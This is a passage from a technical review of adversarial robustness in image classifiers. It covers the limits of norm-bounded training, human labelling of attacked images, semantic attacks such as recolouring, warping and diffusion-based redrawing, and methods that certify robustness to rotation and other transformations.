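where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, and E remains. For training images of perfect quality, the fitted value of E was 0.48. The researchers converted loss into accuracy with a straight line,

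accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L,

which gives 89.8% for L = 0.48. So even an unlimited network with unlimited data would, on this estimate, level off at about 90%.

This is close to the 90.46% for people, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that invalid images cause the limit. But a more flexible version of their formula put E at 0.52, which by the same conversion gives 86.8%. Both model accuracies are for an attack weaker than AutoAttack, which gives scores about one point lower. The remaining loss could also come from the training method or the type of network, since all the models shared one basic design. The 90.46% also reflects mistakes that people make without any attack.

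In practice, computing power sets a tighter limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. Training their best model took slightly more than 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method could make it obsolete.

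### Twice and four times the usual radius

Addepalli and colleagues instead assumed that every image within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph keeps its human label, because they considered the changes imperceptible. At 16/255, they expected some images to look unchanged and others to look partly altered. They judged that attacks at 32/255 often change the class, and concluded that robustness at that radius has no practical relevance. They based these judgements on examples rather than a study of human labellers. The labels collected by Bartoldson and colleagues contradict the assumption about 8/255 for a small share of images.

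Addepalli and colleagues' examples do match the ImageNet experiment on which attacks change what people see. At 16/255, an attack guided by an adversarially trained network made a frog look partly like a deer. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network left the picture recognisable, as did the Square Attack. They also found that a photograph's contrast affects whether an attack can change its class within a given radius. This is plausible, because a small change can cover up a faint object.

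They attribute the loss of accuracy on unmodified images at the larger training radius to wrong labels in training. But for TRADES, one of the four training methods they compared, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 also reduced the accuracy it was meant to improve. Accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 fell from 19.27% to 10.10%. Wrong labels alone do not readily explain that drop, so training at the larger radius probably runs into other difficulties.

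For ImageNet at 16/255, the main example is the tabby cat with a shower-curtain pattern. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* lists the classifier's five highest probabilities for the altered picture: "shower curtain" 0.236, "tabby" 0.157, "quilt" 0.140, "tiger cat" 0.122 and "Egyptian cat" 0.075. The two fabrics total 0.376 and the three cats 0.354, so the classifier still gave cats almost as much probability as fabrics.

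The attacker also generates the pattern without looking at the photograph, and a single pattern can fool a network on up to 90% of the images tested. One faint pattern is unlikely to make people see a different object in that many photographs. More likely, the networks respond too strongly to the pattern.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports human labels for CIFAR-10 images attacked at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 (about 25/255) or an ℓ₂ distance of 6. Half of the 198 people recruited online labeled images for the ℓ∞ radius and half for the ℓ₂ distance. Each person saw one of three versions of the images: unmodified, attacked while staying visually similar to the original, or attacked while becoming visually dissimilar. The researchers controlled similarity with SSIM, a formula that compares local patterns of brightness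 and contrast. All the attacks targeted an adversarially trained network.

| Images | Correct answers, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Confidence (1 to 5) | Correct answers, ℓ₂ 6 | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 91% | 4.45 | 93% | 4.31 |
| Attacked, similar | 79% | 3.98 | 89% | 4.37 |
| Attacked, dissimilar | 36% | 3.04 | 57% | 2.97 |

At the same ℓ₂ distance of 6, people could label one set of attacked images almost as easily as the originals, but the other set misled them 43% of the time. A single radius therefore allows both harmless changes and changes that alter what people see, and the worst-case definition of robust accuracy includes both.

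People in this study still gave the original class 36% of the time, well above the 10% expected from random guessing. The study therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Tramèr and colleagues cite it for, which is that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people. Sharif and colleagues counted wrong answers but did not report whether people agreed on a new class, and the drop in confidence suggests that many participants were unsure what they saw. In the terms used here, a large share of the images may have been "no class".

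The MNIST experiment turned out differently. A member of the team edited digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels, and people then labeled them as the original digit only 3% of the time. Their confidence stayed high, at 4.19. People evidently saw a definite new class in the edited digits, whereas many seem to have seen a damaged picture in the photographs at this radius.

The evidence that changes of 32/255 can reach another class is visual. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes large attacks on an adversarially trained network that produce pictures resembling another class. Tramèr and colleagues give the size of these changes on CIFAR-10 as 32/255. Blending the original with the attacked picture gives a smooth series of plausible-looking intermediate images.

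Each blend uses only a fraction of the full change, so people will start to see the new class at some radius below 32/255. If they switched halfway along the series, that radius would be 16/255. Finding the actual radius would require human labels for the intermediate images.

Such pictures could also be used to test other models. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using a network that is robust to small changes to automate the search for invariance examples beyond MNIST. The attack changes the prediction of the network that guides it, so the resulting picture is not an invariance example for that network. A different network with a larger training radius may still predict the original class. If it does, and people confirm that the picture shows the new class, that network has made an invariance error.

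## Does norm-bounded training protect against semantic attacks?

Norm-bounded adversarial training protects against some semantic attacks. It makes ImageNet networks harder to fool with warped, snowy or finely textured versions of a photograph, even when these lie far outside the norm ball used in training. It does little against fog and leaves networks vulnerable to strong recolouring. In one experiment, it made networks easier to fool by changing the layout of a scene. These comparisons depend on how strong each attack is and on whether the attacked images still show their original class.

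### What the attacker changes

The simplest semantic attacks move the picture. An attacker tries many combinations of rotation and shift and keeps one that the model gets wrong. The objects and colours stay the same, and people still recognise a tilted goldfinch. Elastic deformation lets each part of the picture move separately. In the version used by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, the pixel at position (i, j) takes its new value from a nearby position:

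x′(i, j) = x((i, j) + V(i, j)),

where V gives the distance and direction. The attacker limits the raw displacements to between 0.25 and 16 pixels, depending on the strength of the attack, and then blurs them. Neighbouring pixels therefore move together, so that objects bend instead of breaking up. People can usually name a slightly bent object, though perhaps not a severely bent one.

Colour attacks leave every object in place. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tests several, including a 2018 attack by Hosseini and Poovendran that shifts each pixel's hue and saturation but keeps its brightness. Because the pattern of light and dark survives, people can still recognise most objects by shape. The original label is less reliable for classes that depend on colour, since an orange shifted towards yellow may look like a lemon. Natural Color Fool (2022) recolours separate regions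 of a picture using colours found in real scenes.

Other attacks use a generative model to change a named attribute. For SemanticAdv, Qiu and colleagues trained such a model on pictures labelled with attributes. An attacker can then adjust these attributes, for example by changing only the hair colour in a portrait, until a classifier fails. People should still give the picture the same label as long as the attribute is irrelevant to the class, as hair colour is to a person's identity. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) change the internal activations of an image generator, which control everything from the layout of a scene to its texture, so they don't need a list of attributes.

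The newest attacks redraw the whole picture with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, compress a photograph into a shorter list of numbers, z, and add noise for τ steps. They then add a change δ,

z_τ (attacked) = z_τ + δ,

and run the steps in reverse to obtain a new picture. Earlier attacks of this type had to store every denoising step to calculate how δ should change, so they could afford only a few steps. Pan and colleagues reconstruct the steps when needed, which keeps memory use constant.

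Only the starting photograph and the diffusion model's training on ordinary pictures keep the class from changing here. Pan and colleagues also confine δ to the low-frequency part of z, which changes gradually across the image, and call this part semantically stable. But they find that it carries the picture's global structure and the shapes of objects, so restricting changes to this part does not obviously preserve the label a human would give.

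An attacker can even start from a written description. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, look for an image x that satisfies

x ∈ S(Text) and M(x) ∈ A(Text),

where S(Text) is the set of images that fit the description, M is the target model and A(Text) contains the outputs that conflict with the description. Without an original photograph, there is no pixel change to measure and no ball to compare it with.

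The image should keep its class because the diffusion model generates images that match the description. However, Hu and colleagues warn that an attacker who optimises through the whole generation process may fool the diffusion model instead of the classifier. The image may then no longer match the description, and the classifier's label for it may be correct. To reduce this risk, they limit the ℓ₂ distance between the attacked image and the one the diffusion model would otherwise have generated.

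### Five kinds of attack on ImageNet

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against five kinds of attack and tested how far robustness to one kind carried over to the others. Three kinds were norm-bounded (ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁), and a fourth was elastic deformation. The fifth changed JPEG coefficients, the numbers a JPEG file uses to store patterns of light and dark. Each kind came in six or seven strengths, making 32 attacks in total. The networks classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes at the full 224-by-224 resolution.

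Training in an ℓ₂ ball protected better than training in an ℓ∞ ball against every kind of attack except ℓ∞ attacks, where it did slightly worse. This held in a comparison of ℓ₂ radii from 1.2 to 18.8 with ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 16/255. The choice of norm therefore affects protection against warping, even though neither norm describes warping.

The study also reports that robustness to one kind of change can hurt robustness to another, based on networks trained against elastic deformation. Training with displacements of 4 pixels or more improved accuracy against equally strong deformation but reduced it against all the other kinds of attack. Protection against a semantic change can therefore reduce norm-bounded robustness, but this experiment does not show that norm-bounded training reduces robustness to semantic changes.

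Kang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, in which models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes remained vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. The training may still have helped, because a model can be more robust than an undefended one and still fail often.

### Attacks kept out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a benchmark that the same team built next. It scores a model on six attacks that developers should not use in training: ℓ₁, JPEG, elastic deformation, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a computed texture of short stripes). The attacker adjusts the fog or snow to confuse the model as much as possible. Faint snowflakes with well-chosen intensities and directions did more harm than heavy random snow.

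Attacks of different kinds have no common unit of strength. The benchmark therefore tests each attack A at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆, and compares the model with networks trained against that very attack:

score(A) = 100 · Σₖ accuracy(A, εₖ) / Σₖ best(A, εₖ).

Here best(A, εₖ) is the highest accuracy that adversarial training against A achieved at strength εₖ. A score of 50 means the model's total accuracy across the attack strengths is half that of the networks trained against A.

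The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on the 100 classes. During training, the size of each attack varied at random between zero and the radius shown. The last column is the average score over the six attacks.

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | ℓ∞ score | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
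| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ₂, 0.59 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| ℓ₂, 1.18 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| ℓ₂, 2.35 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| ℓ₂, 4.71 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ₂, 9.41 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ₂, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

At the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, ℓ∞ training tripled the average score and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 2.8 percentage points. ℓ₂ training did even better at larger radii. It substantially improved the scores for every unforeseen attack except fog, even for attacks that have little in common with ℓ₂ changes, such as snow, Gabor noise and elastic deformation.

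The average makes norm-bounded training look somewhat better than it is against semantic attacks, because ℓ₁ is itself a norm and the JPEG attack is an ℓ∞ attack on coefficients instead of pixels. But these two cannot account for the whole gain. Even if the best ℓ₂ network had scored 100 on both, its other four scores would have to average

(6 · 50.7 − 200) / 4 ≈ 26.

The ordinary network's four scores average at most 6 · 14.0 / 4 = 21, and they reach 21 only if it scored zero on ℓ₁ and JPEG.

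As the radius used in ℓ∞ training increases, the ℓ∞ score keeps rising up to 16/255, but the average score on unforeseen attacks peaks at about 4/255 and then falls. A developer who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would choose the network trained at 16/255, which scores almost five points lower on unforeseen attacks and is nine points less accurate on unmodified images than the one trained at 4/255.

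Lower accuracy on unmodified images explains only part of this decline. Between radii of 4/255 and 32/255, that accuracy falls by about 16% of its value, but the average score falls by 25%. The ℓ₂ network with the largest radius is even less accurate on unmodified images and still scores 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ training at large radii fits a network too closely to ℓ∞ changes. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks together raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice the computation.

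A high score does not rule out excessive invariance. The benchmark's largest ℓ₂ radius is 18.8, close to the distance of 19 at which Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple. All six attacks are meant to preserve the class, so a network that ignored such a replacement would lose no points. The benchmark's strongest attacks also come close to confusing people. Each attack's upper limit is the strength at which either accuracy after adversarial training falls below 25% or the images start to confuse human viewers.

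Training without attacks can help too. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised the average score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. Accuracy on unmodified images rose from 94.2% to 95.1%. (These networks were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the test ignored 900 of them, so their accuracy is not comparable with the figures in the table.) AugMix did nothing against the JPEG attack, but its scores on elastic deformation, fog, snow and Gabor noise averaged 25.8. That is close to the minimum of 26 calculated for the best ℓ₂ network, whose true average may be much higher.

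### Layout, shape and texture

In their abstract, Dunn and colleagues appear to contradict these results by calling adversarial training against pixel changes "counterproductive" for semantic robustness. Their data support this for changes to a scene's large features, but show that the training helps against changes to finer features.

The attack uses BigGAN, which generates images of ImageNet classes through a sequence of layers. The early layers mostly determine layout and shape, while the later ones add texture and fine edges. The attacker changes the activations in chosen layers, gradually raising the limit on the size of the change until the classifier predicts a wrong class picked in advance. In one case, a classifier labelled a volcano as a goldfish after the attack darkened the sky, added lava and slightly flattened the mountain.

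The table shows the average size of the change at which the attack succeeded. A larger number means the classifier was harder to fool.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unmodified images | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.15% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ₂ training | 57.90% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 55.45% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
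| EfficientNet-B4, no adversarial training | 85.16% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

An attacker who could change only the first six layers needed a change about a third as large for the adversarially trained networks as for the ordinary ResNet-50. The required change was about five times as large in the middle layers, 14 to 19 times as large in the last six, and more than eight times as large when the attacker could use all the layers. An attacker who can use all the layers can choose whichever kind of change works best, so in this setting the adversarially trained networks were clearly more robust.

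EfficientNet-B4, which had no adversarial training, was as hard to fool as the adversarially trained networks when the attacker could use all the layers, and far harder to fool when the attacker could use only the first six. Its accuracy on unmodified images was also at least 27 percentage points higher. Its architecture and training method both differ from those of the other networks, so we can't tell which made it more robust.

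The sizes are only rough estimates of the smallest change that would fool each network. An attacker with access to all the layers can leave the first and last six alone, so the smallest change for all layers can't be larger than for the middle six. Yet for the network trained in ℓ₂, the table gives 36 for all layers and 21 for the middle six. One likely reason is that the limit rises by 3% plus 0.1 after every search step, so a slow search ends with a large number even if a smaller change would have worked. By this rule, the limit reaches 33 after roughly 70 steps and 89 after roughly 100. The averages may also cover different images, because Dunn and colleagues left out those whose class had changed.

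They also give the radius for the ℓ₂ training as 0.3, which may be a misprint for the usual 3.0. A radius of 0.3 would hardly explain the low accuracy of 57.90% on unmodified images, since training at 0.59 reduced accuracy on such images by just 0.1 points in the benchmark.

One person, who did not know the purpose of the study, labelled every original and attacked picture as showing the stated class, something else, something unclear or nothing meaningful. The comparison uses only attacked pictures that this person judged to still show the original class. Relying on one labeller is a limitation, but the check rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the attack had changed what the pictures showed.

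The harm did not recur on MNIST, where adversarial training helped against changes to the generator's later layers and made no clear difference against changes to the earlier ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that this is because pixel changes and semantic changes differ less when the images are small, simple digits.

### What separates gains from losses

Norm-bounded training seems to help most when a semantic change affects fine detail. Snow, Gabor noise and changes to a generator's last layers alter texture, and warping changes pixel values mainly along edges. Fog and changes to the generator's first layers affect broad areas. Dunn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pixel-robust classifiers perform worse on corruptions concentrated in low frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness across the image.

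They explain the pattern by the features each network relies on. Ordinary networks depend heavily on texture, so an attacker who can change only the layout has little effect on them. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small textures and use larger features instead. Some of these are also unreliable, such as a background that often appears with a certain object, and an attacker can exploit them by changing the layout. The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

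Measured transfer also depends on the strength of the attack. In the benchmark, a network trained at a very large ℓ₂ radius, about 38, appeared to withstand slight elastic deformation, but at larger displacements it was much less accurate than against ℓ₂ attacks. A study that tested only slight deformation would have reported good transfer. An attack strong enough to fool every model would hide real differences between them.

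Norm-bounded training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images, which some comparisons leave out. If an attacker may leave an image unchanged, for example by rotating it by zero degrees, accuracy under attack can't exceed accuracy on unmodified images. The ResNet-50 trained in ℓ₂ is about 18 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than the ordinary one. A semantic attack must therefore lower the ordinary network's accuracy by at least 18 points more than the adversarially trained network's before the adversarially trained one is more accurate under attack. Dunn and colleagues excluded images that a classifier had already mislabelled, so their measurements do not reflect this gap.

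### Recolouring and redrawing

Fazlija and colleagues more recently attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the most robust network of that type on RobustBench. They ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs.

The three colour attacks were the shift in hue and saturation, Natural Color Fool, and cAdv, which feeds altered colour hints to a network that colours pictures. The study calls the hue and saturation shift SemAdv, but it is unrelated to the SemanticAdv attack by Qiu and colleagues. Among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack changes the compressed form of the picture while using the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the picture's structure. ACA searches among the pictures that a diffusion model can produce.

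AdvPP, the remaining diffusion attack, draws pictures from a combined probability distribution,

p(x) ∝ p_victim(x | target class) · p_distance(x | original).

The first factor favours pictures that the classifier assigns to the wrong target class. The second favours pictures that a generative model rates as close in meaning to the original. That model may have learned from transformations meant to preserve the subject, so whether people would still give the picture its original label depends on how well those transformations preserve it.

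The table orders the attacks by how often they fooled the network. Human participants gave the ratings, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Hue and saturation shift | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
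| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

A network with leading robustness within its norm ball misclassified 92% of the photographs after strong recolouring, but only 14% after a simpler colour shift. Neither figure describes colour attacks in general, because the attacks used the settings from their original papers, which were not matched for strength. The test also used only photographs that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, so the attacks would probably succeed more often on a typical sample.

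These success rates alone do not show how much the adversarial training helped, because that would require running the same attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50. The ratings are weak evidence of one benefit. Natural Color Fool and cAdv produced more garish pictures than the examples in their original papers, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the robust network may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. They also mention the simpler explanation that the original papers may have picked their best-looking examples.

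The more successful attacks were generally more visible. Ranking the six attacks by success rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how modified their pictures looked, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this result if robust networks are hard to fool without an obvious change.

### Do the attacked images keep their class?

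Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions. People must still give the attacked image x′ its original class, the model must get it wrong, and the image must look about as unmodified as real ones. If R(x) is a person's rating of how real an image looks, the third condition is

|mean R(x′) − mean R(x)| ≤ Δ.

They set the tolerance Δ at 0.2 points on the five-point scale, based on how much the ratings of real images varied between groups of participants.

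Their main study tested only this third condition. The 346 participants each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one of the six attacks. All had passed a colour-vision test and had spotted the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers then used an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a difference of more than 0.2 in either direction.

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. A study can fail this test simply because it has too few participants, but the smallest gap here was 1.11, more than five times the tolerance. On average, then, people who were looking for edits could tell the attacked images from real ones. Someone who saw a single picture without expecting edits might well miss the change.

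AdvPP and ACA also made people less certain about the real photographs, whose average ratings fell from around 1.0 to 0.59 with AdvPP and 0.72 with ACA. Participants in these two groups took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 for the others. Comparing only the attacked images' ratings would miss the lower ratings for real photographs, which is a reason to look at the gap between real and attacked images.

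An image can look edited and still be a valid semantic attack. If a goldfinch photo has a purple cast, people can still name the bird, so a classifier that labels it as anything else is wrong. A diffusion model can also redraw the goldfinch as a convincing house finch. That picture looks unmodified, but "house finch" is now the correct label. Whether the classifier has made a mistake therefore depends on the class the image shows, though looking unmodified still matters if the attacker has to get past a human reviewer.

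The success rates in the table are therefore upper limits on the share of valid attacks:

valid success rate = success rate · share of successful images that keep their class.

This matters most for ACA. According to Fazlija and colleagues, it produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly. If, for example, people still named the original class in 70% of the successful images, the valid success rate would be 30% instead of 42.8%. The colour attacks leave shapes in place, so their images probably keep their class more often, but only human labels could confirm this.

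Automated measures are a poor substitute for people even for judging appearance. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures of image quality, and the combination ranked Natural Color Fool first and ACA last, although participants had found the Natural Color Fool images the most obviously modified. The team also tested 15 measures that compare an attacked image with its original. The best, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings. New attack papers still rely on such measures. Pan and colleagues, for example, compare attacks using LPIPS, a similarity measure that does not account for the class an image shows.

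Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI vision-language model that accepts both pictures and text, to rate the same kinds of images on the same scale. It correctly gave negative ratings to 94.7% of the Natural Color Fool images and 61.4% of the ACA images, but to only 29.5% of the AdvPP images. It also correctly gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. Rating all the images from one attack with GPT-4o would cost at most about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people.

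GPT-4o judged whether the pictures looked edited, so these results do not show whether it would have named the objects correctly. A model may recognise or misidentify the goldfinch whether or not it notices the edit.

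## Can the allowed changes be defined by meaning instead of pixels?

Researchers can define the allowed changes by meaning when one or two numbers describe the change, such as the angle of a rotation. They can then prove that a network's prediction stays the same over a range of angles. Nobody has an equally exact definition of every change that people would consider harmless. Learned measures of similarity, a separate radius for each image, and limits inside an image generator each capture part of what people mean by harmless, but each has gaps that an attacker can use.

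### Limiting an angle instead of a pixel difference

A named transformation is a function g that takes an image x and a setting t, such as an angle, and returns the changed image. The allowed set is

S(x) = { g(x, t) : −T ≤ t ≤ T }.

For rotations of up to 10 degrees, T is 10, and the attacker chooses a single number, the angle, whereas an attacker in a pixel ball chooses 150,528 numbers for an ImageNet photograph.

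The set still reaches far outside the usual ball. Take a picture whose left half is black and whose right half is white. Turning it by 10 degrees around its centre sweeps the edge across about 112² · tan 10° ≈ 2,212 pixels, and each of them switches three values between 0 and 1. The sizes of the change are

‖δ‖∞ = 1 and ‖δ‖₂ ≈ √(3 · 2,212) ≈ 81,

which are about 64 and 27 times the usual ImageNet radii. Slightly more than a tenth of a degree is enough to leave the ℓ₂ ball.

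### Turning a rotation into an ordinary proof

A tester can try a million angles and still miss one in between that fools the network. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, close this gap with a method called Semantify-NN. They hold the image fixed and place the transformation in front of the classifier f as extra layers:

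f_sem(t) = f(g(x, t)).

The only input to the combined network is t. Proving that its prediction stays the same whenever |t| ≤ T is an ordinary norm-bounded proof in one dimension, so existing tools can do it.

These tools need g in a form they can handle, such as a combination of ReLUs. A ReLU returns 0 for a negative number and leaves a positive one unchanged. Brightness and contrast changes are easy to write this way. If c is the change in contrast and b the change in brightness, a pixel value x becomes u = (1 + c) · x + b, and cutting u off at 0 and 1 gives ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1).

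A cruder method calculates the range of each pixel value across all the settings, then certifies every combination of values in those ranges. Most of these combinations are not recoloured versions of the picture, because one pixel may shift towards green while its neighbour shifts towards purple. For one CIFAR-10 network, the cruder method certified hue shifts of up to about 1.7 degrees around the colour wheel on average, compared with 58 degrees for Semantify-NN. The smallest shift at which a search found an error averaged 87 degrees.

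Rotation is harder because pixel values change very irregularly with the angle. The proof tools replace irregular functions with straight-line bounds. Mohapatra and colleagues show that, as a result, a single run covering a set of rotated images also covers every weighted average of them, and some averages may belong to another class. For example, averaging a stroke tilted to the left with the same stroke tilted to the right gives an X. Such a run could never verify a network that correctly recognised the other class.

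They therefore split the range into half-degree intervals, each with 100 subdivisions. For a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average guaranteed rotation from 0.008 to 10.65 degrees. A search for errors found them at 30.81 degrees. For a simple MNIST network, the average guaranteed rotation rose from 0.6 to 46 degrees.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) improves the straight-line bounds themselves. Its system, DeepG, samples settings of the transformation, fits straight-line bounds to the resulting pixel values and adjusts the bounds so that they also hold between the samples. DeepG handles combinations of transformations, such as rotation followed by scaling.

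### Covering a rotation with small balls

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extends randomised smoothing, the noisy-copy method of certification, to specific transformations. For brightness, each copy of the picture is brightened or darkened by a random amount instead of having random static added. An attacker who brightens the picture by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every copy's random shift, so the earlier formula for the certified radius still applies, with the radius measured in brightness. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the top class must win about 84% of the copies for the prediction to be guaranteed against every shift of up to 0.4. Such a shift can be as large as 155 in ℓ₂, over fifty times the usual radius.

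This doesn't work for rotation. Each turn blends neighbouring pixels, so two turns of 5 degrees give a blurrier picture than one turn of 10. Li and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

1. They rotate the picture to N evenly spaced angles in the range.
2. They compute M, an upper bound on the ℓ₂ distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest of these N pictures.
3. They certify each of the N pictures with ordinary random static and take the smallest certified radius, R.
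4. If R is greater than M and all N pictures get the same class as the original, the certified balls cover the entire range.

For the black and white picture, suppose the static has strength 0.5 and the copies always split 90% to 10%, so R is about 0.64. Neighbouring angles can then be roughly 0.044 degrees apart, so about 460 balls cover all rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction. Each ball is tiny, but together they reach a picture 81 away from the original.

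This semantic guarantee thus relies on norm-bounded robustness, and Mangal and colleagues defend research on norms partly for reasons like this. However, the guarantee uses balls around hundreds of rotated pictures, while the usual robust accuracy covers only the ball around the original.

Li and colleagues compare the share of test images that each method both classified correctly and certified. A "≤" marks an upper limit on a method's score.

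| Dataset | Change | TSS | DeepG | Semantify-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, ±50° | 97.4% | ≤ 85.8% (±30° only) | ≤ 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | ≤ 49.4% |
| ImageNet | Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | – | – |
| MNIST | Size, ±30% | 97.2% | 85.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Size, ±30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | – |
| ImageNet | Size, ±30% | 26.4% | – | – |

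TSS scores highest in every row, but its guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence, while DeepG and Semantify-NN give strict proofs. Li and colleagues also stopped the competing methods after 1,000 seconds per image, so the time limit may explain some of their low scores.

*Certified geometric robustness* (2026) also provides strict proofs, using a method called Super-DeepG. It reports significantly better certified accuracy than FGV, an earlier fast verifier, on networks that were not trained on rotated or otherwise transformed images. Some of these networks had only ordinary adversarial training with projected gradient descent.

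### What the guarantees cost

On ImageNet, the loss of accuracy depends on the kind of change. The ordinary network in the last column correctly labels 74.4% of unattacked photographs.

| Change | TSS, unattacked | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
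| Gaussian blur | 59.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Size, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, TSS lowers accuracy on unattacked photographs only slightly and greatly improves accuracy under attack. The guarantee assumes that brightened values are not cut off at white, as they would be in an ordinary image file. Certifying rotation lowers accuracy on unattacked photographs by 28 percentage points, and under attack the certified network does barely better than the ordinary one. For changes of size, it does worse than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues explain that a rotation or a change of size alone is too weak to fool the ordinary network often. A better attack might still lower the ordinary network's score, but the certified score is a lower bound for any attack within the certified range.

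When the attacker could rotate the photograph and change its brightness by up to 0.2, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 21.2%. The certified network had 36.8% accuracy under attack and 26.8% certified accuracy.

### Unnamed changes and changes of class

A certificate covers only the changes it names, such as rotation, but the training behind it can help somewhat with other changes. Li and colleagues tested this on photographs with random corruptions such as fog, snow and frost at the highest severity. A network trained on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts labelled 21.9% of these ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for one trained with AugMix, which uses random mixtures of simple edits. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 67.4%, 53.9% and 65.6%, in the same order.

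A named change can also alter the class. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a network certified for all rotations of a 6 would have to mislabel the 9. The limit T, like the radius of a norm ball, can be too large. The shift of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet is probably too large, because the photographs are only 224 pixels wide and a small object near the edge can disappear from view. In Semantify-NN's experiments with German traffic signs, the guaranteed hue shift for one network averaged about 139 degrees, which is more than enough to turn a red border green, and nobody asked people whether the sign would still mean the same.

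Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, provide a clear example with haze. They mix every pixel with a haze colour C,

x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C,

so at ε = 1 the picture is a single solid colour. Two of their networks for speed-limit signs seemed almost immune to haze on one of the seven signs. The reason was that both networks gave the solid colour that sign's label. Counting this as robustness rewards them for naming a sign on a blank picture.

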